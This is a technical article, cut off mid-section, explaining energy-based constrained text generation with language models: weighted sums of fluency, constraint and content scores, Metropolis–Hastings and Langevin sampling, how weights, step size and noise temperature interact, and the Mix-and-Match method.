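# Energy-based constrained text generation with Langevin dynamics and competing energy terms

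## Text generation as sampling from a sum of scores

Energy-based constrained text generation methods make a language model write text that meets particular requirements, such as a positive tone or the presence of four given words, without retraining the model. Each method assigns every possible text a number called its energy, which is the sum of scores for fluency, for the requirements, and sometimes for closeness to a source text. Texts with lower energy are more probable. The methods generate text by sampling from the resulting probability distribution, and several do so with Langevin dynamics, a procedure that originated in a physical model of particles moving in a fluid.

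The scores can favor different texts. The most probable continuation of a film review may be a complaint, while a string such as "great great great" may score highest for positive sentiment. Whether a method produces a positive review, a negative one or a string of adjectives depends on how heavily it weights each score and on how its sampler moves. Most of the experiments used models about the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and generated a few dozen tokens at most. It is largely unknown how well the findings apply to much larger models and longer texts.

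### Writing from left to right

Language models work on tokens: whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 of them. A left-to-right model takes the tokens written so far and returns a probability for each vocabulary item as the next one. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the probability of a whole text y = (y₁, …, yₙ):

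p(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

This factorisation is an identity of probability theory, which *Large Language Models* (2026) derives by recursion. The only approximation is the network's estimate of each factor. Ou (2022) points out in *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* that the vocabulary needs a special end-of-text token. Without it, the probabilities of all texts of any single length would add up to 1, so the total over all lengths would be infinite.

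A program generates text by picking a next token, appending it and repeating. It may take the most probable token every time, keep several promising candidate sequences in parallel (beam search), or draw at random from the more probable tokens (top-k and nucleus sampling). All of these methods take little compute, since each new token takes one run of the network.

The same order of work makes a requirement on the whole text hard to impose. Suppose a review has to end happily. By Bayes' rule, the correct probability of the next token is proportional to a product of two factors:

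p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) × p(happy ending | y₁, …, yₜ)

The language model supplies the left-hand factor. The right-hand factor is the probability that a text with this beginning will turn out happily, averaged over every way of finishing it. A single run of the model does not compute this average. Keyword constraints raise the same difficulty. If a sentence must contain "dog", "throw", "catch" and "frisbee", each token is a good choice only if the sentence can still be continued fluently to include the missing words.

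Qin, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *COLD Decoding*, give the example "The __ has eight legs". The words that determine the answer come after the blank, so a left-to-right decoder fills the blank before processing them. Some earlier systems dealt with this by training classifiers on unfinished texts to estimate the missing factor at each step. Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2022), in *Mix and Match*, object that this takes extra training and labelled data, even though the property belongs to the complete text and good ready-made classifiers for it often exist.

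### One number for a whole text

An energy-based model drops the left-to-right order and scores the complete text at once. Its definition is

p(y) = exp(−E(y)) / Z, where Z = the sum of exp(−E(y′)) over all possible texts y′

E can be almost any function that takes a text and returns a number. The exponential makes the result positive, and dividing by Z, the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to 1. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) notes that adding the same constant to every energy leaves the distribution unchanged, so only differences in energy matter. A text whose energy is 1 lower than another's is about 2.7 times as probable, and one whose energy is 5 lower is about 150 times as probable. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, raising the probability of one text lowers the total probability of the others.

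Computing Z exactly for sequences of twenty tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary would mean scoring about 10⁹⁴ sequences. A left-to-right model avoids this problem because each of its factors sums to 1 over only 50,257 options, and it can still serve as an energy. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) writes the energy of a text as minus the logarithm of its probability, which is a sum over its tokens. With that choice, Z is 1, but adding another score to the energy means that computing Z exactly again requires scoring every sequence.

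The survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) describes several energy-based language models that train a new network as the energy function, including a redesigned transformer. The methods covered here build the energy function from existing models, training at most a small classifier, and focus on how to sample from it.

### Multiplying experts, adding energies

The reason for adding scores comes from a proposal about combining probability models. *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (Hinton, 2002) suggested multiplying the distributions of several simple models, or "experts", and dividing by the total so that the result sums to 1. In one of the paper's examples, one expert could ensure that the tenses in a sentence agree, another that subject and verb agree in number, and another that size adjectives tend to come before colour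 adjectives. Each expert captures little of English. But a sentence that any one expert makes very improbable is also improbable under the product, so the sentences that remain probable are roughly those that satisfy every expert.

Hinton contrasts multiplying the experts' distributions with averaging them, which produces a mixture. A mixture can never be sharper than its sharpest member, whereas a product can be far sharper than any of them. One could sample from a product by having each expert generate a text independently and starting again until they all produced the same one. This illustrates the sampling problem, because the procedure defines the distribution clearly but would take far too long in practice.

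Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, multiplying two distributions means adding their energies:

exp(−E₁(y)) × exp(−E₂(y)) = exp(−(E₁(y) + E₂(y)))

In an invented example, a language model assigns an energy of 30 to the film review "The film was dull and far too long" and 33 to "The film was a joy from start to end", so the model alone makes the complaint about 20 times as probable as the praise. A second energy term is minus the logarithm of a sentiment classifier's probability that the text is positive. If the classifier gives 0.02 to the complaint and 0.98 to the praise, this term adds about 3.9 and 0.02 to their energies. The totals become 33.9 and 33.0, which makes the praise about 2.4 times as probable as the complaint. If these were the only two candidates, a sampler would still return the complaint in roughly three draws out of ten.

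The general form puts a weight on each term:

E(y) = w₁E₁(y) + w₂E₂(y) + … + wₖEₖ(y)

In *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, Dai and Du (2026) interpret each weight as an exponent on its expert's distribution, so a large weight sharpens that distribution and a small one flattens it. They also show that if each constraint term is the negative logarithm of the true probability that the text has the property, and the properties are independent of one another given the text, then a sum with all weights set to 1 is exactly what Bayes' rule prescribes for fluent text with those properties.

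Real terms seldom meet that condition. A classifier's confidence may be badly calibrated, and a count of changed words is not a log-probability. Separately built scores have no common scale, as Dai and Du observe, so someone has to choose the weights when generating. They advise treating the sum of such scores as an objective to minimise rather than as a product of probability distributions. The formula always defines a distribution over texts of limited length, but not necessarily the one the user intended.

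The terms fall into three kinds:

| Kind of term | What it favours | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency term | Text that a language model finds probable | Minus the log-probability of the text under GPT-2 |
| Constraint term | A required property | Minus the log of a classifier's probability that the text is positive |
| Content term | Closeness to a source or context | The number of positions at which the new text differs from the original (Hamming distance) |

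Each task uses some of these terms. Continuing a prompt in a cheerful tone needs a fluency term and a constraint term. Turning a hostile restaurant review into a friendly one also needs a content term, since otherwise the lowest-energy output would be a friendly sentence about something else. Papers use different sign conventions. Qin and colleagues define scores for which higher is better and put a minus sign in front of the whole sum, which is equivalent.

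### Sampling without the partition function

It is infeasible to list every possible text and pick one by its probability, so these methods use Markov chain Monte Carlo. A program starts from some text and repeatedly makes small changes to it, following rules under which, in the long run, the chain spends time on each text in proportion to its probability. Early states still depend on the starting text, so standard practice is to discard them.

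Metropolis–Hastings is the general recipe. From the current text x, the program draws a candidate x′ from a proposal distribution q(x′ | x), for instance by replacing one word. It then accepts the candidate with probability

min{ 1, exp(E(x) − E(x′)) × q(x | x′) / q(x′ | x) }

and otherwise keeps x, which counts as the next state of the chain. Z has vanished, because it appears in the probability of both texts and cancels. If the proposal is symmetric, so that q drops out as well, the program always accepts a candidate with lower energy and sometimes accepts a worse one: a rise of 2 gets through about one time in seven. Those occasional steps uphill separate sampling from a search for the single best text. The ratio of q's corrects for a lopsided proposal. If the program often proposes changing "bad" to "good" and rarely proposes the reverse, moves towards "good" need a lower acceptance rate,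 or the chain would visit "good" too often.

Metropolis–Hastings needs only the values of the energy, so it works directly on tokens and can use any scoring program as a term, even one that counts words. But a candidate drawn at random from the vocabulary is nearly always nonsense, so a good proposal distribution matters a great deal. Ou lists several systems that propose candidates with a masked language model, a network trained to fill in blanks from the words on both sides.

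Langevin dynamics uses more information. It requires a point x with continuous coordinates and an energy with a gradient ∇E(x), the vector that points in the direction of steepest increase. Each update is

x′ = x − η∇E(x) + √(2η) ξ

where η is the step size and ξ is a vector of fresh random numbers from a standard normal distribution. The gradient part moves the point downhill in energy. Again Z plays no role, since it does not depend on x and so contributes nothing to the gradient. The gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients, so every update is a compromise between the direction that would make the text more fluent and the directions that would make it more positive or closer to its source.

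Without the noise, the update would be plain gradient descent, which settles in the nearest local minimum. The noise lets the point climb out. Independent random pushes partly cancel, so their variances add rather than their sizes, which is why the noise scales with the square root of the step size η. With this scaling, halving η and doubling the number of steps changes neither the total pull of a steady gradient nor the total variance of the noise. The step size therefore fixes the noise factor at √(2η), and a system that sets the two separately samples from a different distribution.

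Even with the right noise, the update is exact only in the limit of very small steps. Any finite step size introduces some bias, which can be removed by treating each Langevin move as a proposal and applying the Metropolis–Hastings test to it. Dai and Du remark that many practitioners who train energy-based models skip this test and run the uncorrected version for a fixed number of steps. Lai and colleagues warn that when the distribution has many separate low-energy regions, local moves can take an extremely long time to pass from one to another, and that the problem grows with the number of dimensions. Text distributions have many such regions and many dimensions.

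### Tokens have no gradient

Langevin dynamics has a more basic problem with text because it relies on gradients. A gradient describes how the energy changes when a coordinate changes by a tiny amount, but no tiny change turns "cat" into "dog". Qin and colleagues describe this as the obstacle to using gradient-based samplers on language, as does Ou. Two workarounds replace the tokens with something continuous.

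A soft sequence holds, at each position, a score for every item in the vocabulary instead of one token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, so a position might be 70 per cent "cat" and 30 per cent "dog". Because the scores can change by tiny amounts, the program can compute gradients. The language model can process this blend because its input is a vector for each token, and a weighted average of vectors is also a vector. At the end, the program has to turn the soft sequence into words, and the energy of the blend may not reliably indicate the energy of the resulting text. Qin and colleagues found that taking the highest-scoring token at each position can produce text that is not fluent, even with a fluency term in the energy.

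The other workaround applies Langevin dynamics directly to those input vectors. *Thinking into the Future* (2026), a paper on training transformers, describes the standard design, in which a language model first looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, a list of numbers. Embeddings have far fewer coordinates than a soft sequence, 15,360 compared with about a million for twenty tokens in the smallest GPT-2. But almost every point in the embedding space lies between tokens and corresponds to no word, so the program needs a projection, which replaces a vector with the nearest embedding of a real token. If a step is too short to bring the vector nearer to another token than to its current one, the projection returns it to where it was.

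Both workarounds restrict which energy terms can be used, because every score must be differentiable and accept a blend or an embedding as input. A word count, for example, needs a smooth substitute.

### Judging the output

Evaluations measure how well the text is written and whether it meets its constraints. For revision tasks, they also measure how much of the source remains, usually by overlap in wording or similarity in meaning.

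The most common measure of fluency is perplexity. An evaluator runs the finished text through a language model, averages minus the log-probability per token, and takes the exponential. A perplexity of 50 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. Mireshghallah and colleagues used the largest GPT-2 for this and reported medians because the values varied so much between sentences. Dull or repetitive text can also have low perplexity, because it is predictable. In their comparison with PPLM, an earlier system that steers GPT-2 with gradients from a classifier, PPLM had much lower perplexity at twenty tokens, 61 against 167, yet one of the PPLM samples they print trails off into "the third the the the". The ranking can also depend on which model scores the text. PPLM generates text with GPT-2, and when they scored the same outputs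 with BERT, the masked language model used in their own system, the ranking reversed.

Two other automatic measures cover part of the gap. The CoLA score comes from a classifier trained on the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatically acceptable or unacceptable. Distinct n-grams measure variety. The evaluator divides the number of different single tokens, pairs and triples in the outputs by the total number of each, so repetition lowers the score. The measures can disagree. On twenty-token texts about set topics, the system from Mireshghallah and colleagues had a slightly worse perplexity than FUDGE, which trains classifiers on partial texts (110 against 105), but a better grammaticality score (0.74 against 0.61). Human raters preferred its texts in 63.5 per cent of comparisons.

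An evaluator can check the constraint by counting keywords or running a classifier. The choice of classifier makes a large difference. The internal classifier is part of the energy, so the sampler searches for texts that score well on it, including texts that exploit its mistakes. An external classifier, which had no part in the generation, gives a fairer test. In the sentiment experiments of Mireshghallah and colleagues, the internal classifier classified 94 to 96 per cent of outputs as having the intended sentiment, while an external one did so for only 65 to 69 per cent.

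The sampler accounts for only part of that drop. PPLM's outputs, which had not been tuned to the internal classifier, also lost 13 to 17 points when scored by the external classifier. This suggests that perhaps half of the 25 to 30 points comes from a general difference between the two classifiers on machine-written text, and the rest from fitting one classifier's peculiarities.

Human ratings remain the check on all of these, but they cover only what the raters are asked. For the sentiment task, Mireshghallah and colleagues had three crowd workers judge which output in each pair was more fluent, and took the majority vote. The workers did not judge whether the text was positive or negative, so the external classifier is the best available evidence of sentiment.

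## How weights, step size and noise act on a sample

Running a Langevin sampler on a weighted sum of scores requires choosing the term weights, the step size and the amount of noise, and each choice changes the effects of the others. The following two examples use invented numbers and are small enough to work out by hand. The first assumes a perfect sampler and varies only one weight. The second keeps the energy as simple as possible and shows how a finite step size affects the result.

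### Three continuations of "The movie"

Suppose a language model could continue "The movie" in only three ways, each five tokens long. The fluency and sentiment energies are negative log-probabilities, as in the film-review example.

| Continuation (invented) | Fluency energy | Sentiment energy | Classifier's probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dull but fluent: "was much too long." | 12 | 4 | 0.02 |
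| Warm and fluent: "is a quiet delight." | 15 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| Praise words: "great superb great lovely great" | 30 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

With E = fluency + α × sentiment, a perfect sampler would return the three texts with these probabilities:

| Weight α | Dull | Warm | Praise words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 4.7% | under 0.001% |
| 1 | 37.8% | 62.2% | under 0.001% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 99.996% | 0.004% |
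| 50 | under 0.001% | 0.007% | 99.993% |

With a weight of 1, the correct value under Bayes' rule if the classifier is accurate, the sampler still returns the complaint in more than a third of the draws. Getting positive output nearly every time therefore requires a weight above 1. At 50, the sampler almost always returns the praise words. Their sentiment score is only 0.49 better than the warm sentence's, but multiplying that difference by 50 gives 24.5, which is more than the 15 units they lose on fluency.

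The lead changes hands where two total energies are equal:

12 + 4α = 15 + 0.5α, so α = 3 / 3.5 ≈ 0.86

15 + 0.5α = 30 + 0.01α, so α = 15 / 0.49 ≈ 30.6

The useful weights lie between these crossovers. The probabilities change gradually around each crossover, because two texts with equal energy are equally probable. The warm sentence has at least 95 per cent of the probability only at weights from about 1.7 to 24.6.

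The upper crossover depends on how much higher the classifier scores bad text than good text. If the classifier gave the warm sentence a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.61, the sentence's sentiment energy would be about 0.05 and the upper crossover would move from 30.6 to 375. If it scored the praise words below the warm sentence, there would be no upper crossover. The weight can therefore be set much less precisely when the classifier confidently recognises ordinary positive prose.

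A sampler also responds to how many texts of each kind there are, whereas a search for the lowest energy is unaffected by this. Suppose there were a thousand equally good strings of praise words for every warm sentence. At a weight of about 16.5, the strings together would become more probable than the warm sentences, although each string would still have higher energy than a warm sentence.

### Why a weight means nothing by itself

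The value 30.6 applies only to one pair of scoring functions. Mireshghallah and colleagues used a sentiment weight of 40 to continue prompts such as "the movie", 100 to change the sentiment of reviews, and 140 to change the formality of sentences. Their fluency term sums raw BERT scores rather than log-probabilities, so these weights can't be compared with those in the invented example, where a weight of 40 would produce praise words.

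The form of the classifier term matters as much as its weight. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, which can be any number, and then converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. If the energy term is minus the log of that probability, it levels off as the logit rises. Raising the logit from 5 to 10 moves the probability from 0.993 to 0.99995 and lowers the energy by less than 0.01. If the energy term is minus the logit itself, the same change lowers the energy by 5, and adding more praise continues to lower it. In the three-sentence example, using logits would move the crossovers from 0.86 and 30.6 to 0.68 and 3.6, so most of the useful range would disappear. Mireshghallah and colleagues describe their classifier term as raw logits in one sentence and write it as minus a log-probability in the next, which makes their weights hard to reuse in another system.

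Langevin dynamics uses the gradients of the energy terms, not their values, so a term also needs a usable gradient at the current text. If the complaint's probability of being positive is 0.02, minus the log-probability falls by about 0.98 for each unit that the logit rises, while minus the plain probability falls by only about 0.02. A constraint based on the plain probability would therefore barely affect the sampler, even though the text badly fails it. Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov (2022) put their classifier constraints in log space in *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* to improve the gradients.

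Text length also affects the balance between energy terms. Mireshghallah and colleagues report average BERT energies of −160 for texts of 12 tokens, −271 for 20 and −692 for 50, or between 13 and 14 units per token, whereas a classifier gives one score however long the text is. Even so, with the classifier's weight fixed at 40, the success rate on the external classifier rose slightly with length. The likely reason is that only differences in energy affect sampling. Their sampler changes one token at a time, and a few well-placed words can make a text positive whether it has 12 tokens or 50. A requirement that affects every clause, such as a formal style, could reduce fluency more as the text grows. These results also come from short texts and a small model.

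Langevin samplers, which move all positions at once, may be more sensitive to text length. If a classifier averages over positions, its pull on each token is roughly a quarter as strong in a 50-token text as in a 12-token text, while the fluency term's pull on each token stays about the same.

Averaging the fluency energy over tokens looks like a simple remedy, but it changes more than the scale. For a text of n tokens,

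fluency / n + α × sentiment = (fluency + nα × sentiment) / n

The sentiment weight is now n times larger, and dividing by n has shrunk every difference in total energy. With the five-token continuations and α = 1, the probability of drawing the praise words rises from about 3 in ten million to 7 in a hundred.

A weight tuned by hand for one task may not suit another. *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter* (2026) tested three ratios of control to fluency for diffusion language models, which write by refining a whole text in stages. It applied the weights to the reward for training a steering policy rather than to a sampling energy, but the trade-off is similar. Turning positive text negative succeeded at least 99.4 per cent of the time at every ratio, so the ratio that favoured fluency worked best. Turning negative text positive succeeded only 35 to 40 per cent of the time and needed the ratio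 that favoured control. Equal weights were best for keywords and length. Pynadath and Zhang (2025) argue in *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* that weighted-sum methods often fail to balance fluency and constraints even after extensive tuning.

### Step size on a curved energy

The three-sentence example took a perfect sampler for granted. To see what a real Langevin chain does, take a single coordinate x and the energy

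E(x) = kx² / 2

Here k is the curvature, the rate at which the slope steepens away from the minimum at 0. If a constraint term has the form x²/2, k is its weight. The probability exp(−kx²/2) describes a normal distribution with variance 1/k, so a heavier weight should hold x closer to 0.

The gradient is kx, and the Langevin update becomes

x′ = x − ηkx + √(2η) ξ = (1 − ηk)x + √(2η) ξ

Each step multiplies the variance v by (1 − ηk)² and then adds 2η from the noise. The variance stops changing when these effects balance:

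v = (1 − ηk)²v + 2η

v = 2η / (1 − (1 − ηk)²) = 1 / (k(1 − ηk/2))

*Rapid Convergence of the Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm* (Vempala and Wibisono, 2019) gives this result, and *From Continuous Dynamics to Practical Gradient-Based Samplers* (Chok, 2026) works through the case k = 1. The target variance is 1/k, so the chain's variance is always too large by a factor of 1/(1 − ηk/2). Running the chain for longer does not help, because it converges to this wider distribution.

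| Weight k | Correct variance | Variance at η = 0.1 | Variance at η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.053 | 1.005 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.267 | 0.205 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.105 |
| 15 | 0.067 | 0.267 | 0.072 |
| 19 | 0.053 | 1.053 | 0.058 |
| 20 | 0.050 | grows without limit | 0.056 |

At η = 0.1, a weight of 10 gives twice the correct variance. Raising the weight to 15 loosens the constraint, although under the energy function a higher weight should tighten it. Every step adds fresh noise with a variance of 2η, so at this step size the variance is at least 0.2 for any weight. When the weight k exceeds 1/η (10 here), each update overshoots the minimum and lands on the other side.

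Doubling the weight from 10 to 20 makes the chain unstable. The factor 1 − ηk is then −1, so x flips from one side of the minimum to the other while the noise accumulates. At k = 30 the factor is −2, and the distance from the minimum roughly doubles with every step. The chain is stable only when 1 − ηk is strictly between −1 and 1, so ηk must stay below 2.

Curvatures add when energy terms do. If the fluency term has curvature a and the constraint term has curvature b before weighting, a chain on their sum is stable only if η(a + αb) is below 2. The step size therefore sets a ceiling on the weight:

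α < (2/η − a) / b

With a = b = 1 and η = 0.1, the ceiling on the weight is 19. If a constraint takes effect only at a weight of 25, the user has to reduce the step size first. Anyone who tunes the step size at one weight and then raises the weight may make the chain unstable and wrongly blame the classifier for the degraded text.

Real energies, unlike quadratics, have curvature that varies from place to place. A quadratic is usually a fair approximation near a minimum, but an overshooting chain soon leaves that region. In a text sampler, the overshoot can move a position to the scores or embedding of an unrelated token without the values diverging. Projecting back to real tokens would then hide the numerical failure but leave the wrong word in the sentence.

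Shorter steps reduce the error but also slow the chain down. Successive values of x have a correlation of 1 − ηk. With η = 0.01 and k = 1, the chain needs about 100 steps before its starting point has lost most of its influence. Chok points out that one step size has to suit every coordinate, so the steepest direction limits the step and the chain moves slowly along the flattest one. A heavily weighted constraint may create such a steep direction, and the step size that keeps the chain stable is then too small to repair the grammar elsewhere in a short run. Rescaling the directions with a matrix can even them out, but Chok warns that this may be infeasible above about a thousand dimensions, and twenty GPT-2 embeddings have more than 15,000 coordinates.

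Small errors in each coordinate also add up. Vempala and Wibisono measure the total by Kullback–Leibler divergence, an average difference in log-probability between two distributions. For the quadratic energy, this divergence grows in proportion to the number of coordinates. With 15,360 coordinates of equal curvature, their formula gives about 2,360 at ηk = 1 and about 10 at ηk = 0.1.

That may be too pessimistic a standard for judging a sampler. *Convergence of Unadjusted Langevin in High Dimensions* (2024) notes that uncorrected chains often work well in very high dimensions and shows that quantities depending on only a few coordinates can be nearly right without tiny steps. This is more encouraging for questions about one position in a sentence than for fluency, which depends on how all the positions fit together.

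The Metropolis–Hastings test would remove the step-size error, but it rejects almost every move when the steps are far too long. Chok does not insist on the test, since an uncorrected chain can be sensible when removing the error isn't worth the extra computation. In that case, Chok advises repeating the run at several small step sizes and checking that the conclusions hold. For constrained text, this check would show whether a poor balance between the energy terms comes from the weights or from the sampler.

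### Noise as a temperature

The quadratic example used the standard noise factor √(2η). Many implementations set the noise separately:

x′ = x − η∇E(x) + sξ

where s is the standard deviation of the noise. To find out which distribution this chain samples, compare it with the standard update for the energy E/T and some step size h:

x′ = x − (h/T)∇E(x) + √(2h) ξ

The two updates are identical if h = s²/2 and h/T = η. Together these give

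T = s² / (2η)

Apart from the step-size error, the chain samples from a distribution proportional to exp(−E/T), where T is the effective temperature. The standard noise factor makes T exactly 1. At step size η = 0.1, this factor is about 0.447. Setting the noise factor s to 0.1 instead lowers T to 0.05, which multiplies every energy difference by 20. Reducing the step size while keeping s fixed raises T. At s = 0.1, going from η = 0.1 to η = 0.001 raises T from 0.05 to 5, so a cautiously small step size can make the output much more random.

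Since T divides the whole energy, only the ratio of each weight to T affects the target distribution. Weights of 1 and 10 at a temperature of 0.1 give the same distribution as weights of 10 and 100 at a temperature of 1. Doubling every weight and halving the step size, with s fixed, also leaves the update unchanged. Readers can therefore learn little from a published weight unless the paper also reports the step size and the noise.

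In the three-sentence example, cooling exaggerates whichever lead the weights have created:

| Weight α | Text with the lowest energy | Its probability at T = 1 | Its probability at T = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Dull | 55% | 98% |
| 1 | Warm | 62% | 99.995% |
| 40 | Praise words | 99% | practically 100% |

Lowering the temperature does not move the crossovers between individual texts, so it cannot correct a badly chosen weight. It does reduce the advantage that one kind of text gets from being more numerous. A thousand equally good strings of praise words lower the upper crossover from 30.6 to 16.5 at T = 1, but only to 29.9 at T = 0.05. This is a reason to sample at a low temperature, because badly formed texts vastly outnumber good ones.

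At T = 0.05, the fluency term raises the language model's probabilities to the twentieth power, so a text that was twice as probable as another becomes about a million times as probable. Repeated runs would therefore return much the same sentence, which might be repetitive or empty.

Reducing the noise does not prevent instability either. In the quadratic example, the variance at temperature T is T / (k(1 − ηk/2)), so ηk must stay below 2 at any temperature.

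Low temperatures are common in practice, sometimes by accident. According to *Learning the Stein Discrepancy for Training and Evaluating Energy-Based Models without Sampling* (2020), most large energy-based models of the time scaled up the gradient relative to the noise because proper Langevin sampling was too slow. *Conditional Energy-Based Models for Implicit Policies* (2022) found an error in the Langevin step of an earlier method for learning control policies, in both the published formula and the code. The paper suggests, without measuring it, that the error made the sampler behave more like gradient descent.

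Langevin dynamics becomes gradient descent in the limit as T goes to 0, as *Generative VoxelNet* (2020) explains. In that work on generating three-dimensional shapes, switching the noise off late in training often improved the results. Optimisation may be the right tool for someone who needs one good output rather than a faithful sample.

But a chain at low temperature is slow to move between alternatives. *Efficient Bayesian Sampling with Langevin Birth-Death Dynamics* (2025) describes how the expected time to cross an energy barrier grows exponentially with the barrier's height. Dividing the energy by a T below 1 raises every barrier by the same factor. For a barrier of 5 units, the exponential factor is about 150 at T = 1 and about 10⁴³ at T = 0.05. Raising a term's weight also raises the barriers that term creates. A text that starts as a fluent complaint may stay one even when a fluent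 compliment has much lower energy, because every path between them passes through high-energy nonsense.

*Non-convex Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2023) develops one remedy, which is to run a hot chain and a cold chain side by side and occasionally swap their positions. The hot chain crosses energy barriers to reach new regions, and the cold chain refines the samples there. Text generation usually uses a single chain that cools as it runs, which takes less compute.

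### Cooling during a run

Annealing means starting at a high temperature T and lowering it step by step. *Learning Energy-Based Models in High-Dimensional Spaces with Multi-scale Denoising Score Matching* (2019) applies it to Langevin dynamics by multiplying the noise by √T, so the chain explores widely before it settles.

The final temperature determines whether the procedure samples or optimises. If the chain cools to T = 1 and stays there long enough, it samples from the distribution defined by the user's energy, apart from step-size error. If it cools towards 0, it becomes an optimiser, and the weights no longer set the proportions in which different texts appear. Qin and colleagues describe lowering the noise as a move "from exploration to optimization", while Kumar and colleagues lower theirs to zero but call the result a sample.

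Cooling towards zero does not guarantee the lowest-energy text either. *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2022) proves convergence for a related process with many interacting particles, but the temperature has to fall so slowly that the gap to the optimum closes only at a logarithmic rate. If the gap shrinks like 1/log t after t steps, halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million. A chain that cools within a few hundred steps will more likely get stuck in a nearby local minimum. Its output then depends on the starting text and the cooling schedule as well as on the energy.

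The theory of annealing towards a fixed final distribution has advanced further. Nitanda, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Slowly Annealed Langevin Dynamics*, study a chain that follows a moving target. The target starts as something easy to sample and gradually turns into the desired distribution, and a factor r says how much the user slows this change down. Their bound on the final Kullback–Leibler divergence has two main parts:

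error ≲ (starting error) × exp(−cr) + A / r

The constant c sums, over the path, how strongly the intermediate targets pull the chain towards them, and A measures how far and how fast the target moves. As annealing slows, the effect of a bad start shrinks exponentially, but the error from lagging behind the target shrinks only in proportion to 1/r. A stretch of easy targets early in the run is enough to remove much of the starting error, even if the pull is weaker elsewhere.

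Finite steps add a third error, which grows with both r and the step size because discretisation errors build up over a longer run. Slower annealing therefore also requires shorter steps. The analysis brings the divergence down to ε² by increasing r like ε⁻² and shrinking the step size like ε⁴, which takes about ε⁻⁶ steps. Reducing the divergence tenfold can thus take a thousand times as many steps. This many steps is enough, but a particular chain may need far fewer.

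Slow annealing also has limits. *Annealed Underdamped Langevin Dynamics* (2026) calls the theory for ordinary Langevin dynamics well understood, and the known results include failures. *Provable Convergence and Limitations of Geometric Tempering for Langevin Dynamics* (2024) examines a standard path that blends the starting distribution into the target by multiplying powers of the two. It shows that convergence can be exponentially slow on a target with two peaks, and that the annealed chain does exponentially worse than plain Langevin dynamics on a certain target with a single peak. *Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo for Flow ODE Sampling* (2026) notes that the uncorrected update does not sample the intermediate targets exactly, however slowly they change. One correction it discusses is to run many chains and reweight them afterwards.

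The case closest to constrained text generation in Nitanda and colleagues' work is sampling from p × exp(−f), where p is a pretrained model and f is a smooth guide. This has the same form as a fluency term plus a constraint term. A variant of their method includes the pretrained model's own motion in each update, so slowing down only has to compensate for the deviation the guide causes. The closer the guided path stays to the model's unguided path, the less slowing is needed. Both versions became more accurate as r grew in two-dimensional tests. They also tried the variant on image generation, but not on text.

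They leave open how to schedule the guide on the way to its final form, which for text would mean deciding how quickly to raise a constraint's weight. Their guarantees also assume a continuous space, exact gradients of the model and a smooth guide. Soft sequences and unprojected embeddings are in a continuous space, but the guarantees do not cover converting them into words.

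## Mix-and-Match: hand-weighted scores and token-by-token acceptance

Mix-and-Match (Mireshghallah et al., 2022) samples from a weighted sum of scores using Metropolis–Hastings instead of Langevin dynamics. It proposes changes one token at a time and accepts or rejects each one. It needs no step size or gradient, so its results show the effect of the term weights without the errors that a finite Langevin step adds.

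### The energy terms

The fluency term comes from BERT. The program masks the first token, runs BERT on the rest of the text, and reads off the raw score for the token it has just hidden. It repeats this at every position, adds the scores and reverses the sign:

E_BERT(X) = −(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

where sᵢ is the raw score of token i given all the other tokens. The constraint term is usually minus the log-probability that a classifier assigns to the required property. For some tasks the system instead counts words from a list, such as verbs that portray a character as active.

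Two content terms compare the text with a source X₀. Hamming distance counts every substitution equally. BERTScore compares the tokens' embeddings in context, so replacing "film" with "movie" lowers the score less than replacing it with "waiter". A higher BERTScore means closer meaning, so it must enter the energy with a minus sign.

Continuing a prompt uses two terms, and revising a source text uses up to four:

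E_prompt(X) = E_BERT(X) + αE_class(X)

E_revise(X) = E_BERT(X) + αE_class(X) + βE_Hamming(X, X₀) + γE_BERTScore(X, X₀)

To continue a prompt, the program fixes the prompt's tokens and fills the remaining positions with mask symbols. To revise a text, it starts from the source and may change any token. The number of tokens stays the same in both cases. Each sweep visits every changeable position once, in random order.

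| Task | Classifier α | Hamming β | BERTScore γ | Sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a prompt with a given sentiment | 40 | – | – | 15 |
| Reverse the sentiment of a Yelp review sentence | 100 | 25 or 50 | – | 8 |
| Change the formality of a sentence | 140 | 15 or 50 | 100 or 300 | 5 |
| Change how active a character seems | 100, plus 100 for the verb count | 50 | – | 8 |

### One step of the sampler

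The sampler comes from *Exposing the Implicit Energy Networks behind Masked Language Models via Metropolis–Hastings* (Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2021). It masks one token of the current text X, and BERT returns a probability q(w) for every token w that could fill the gap. The sampler then draws a token from these probabilities to form the candidate text X′.

The acceptance rule has to correct for BERT's preferences. X and X′ differ only at the masked position, so BERT receives the same input whichever of the two texts the chain is leaving. The probability of proposing the move is therefore q(new), and the probability of proposing the reverse move is q(old). Putting these into the general Metropolis–Hastings rule gives

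acceptance probability = min{ 1, exp(E(X) − E(X′)) × q(old) / q(new) }

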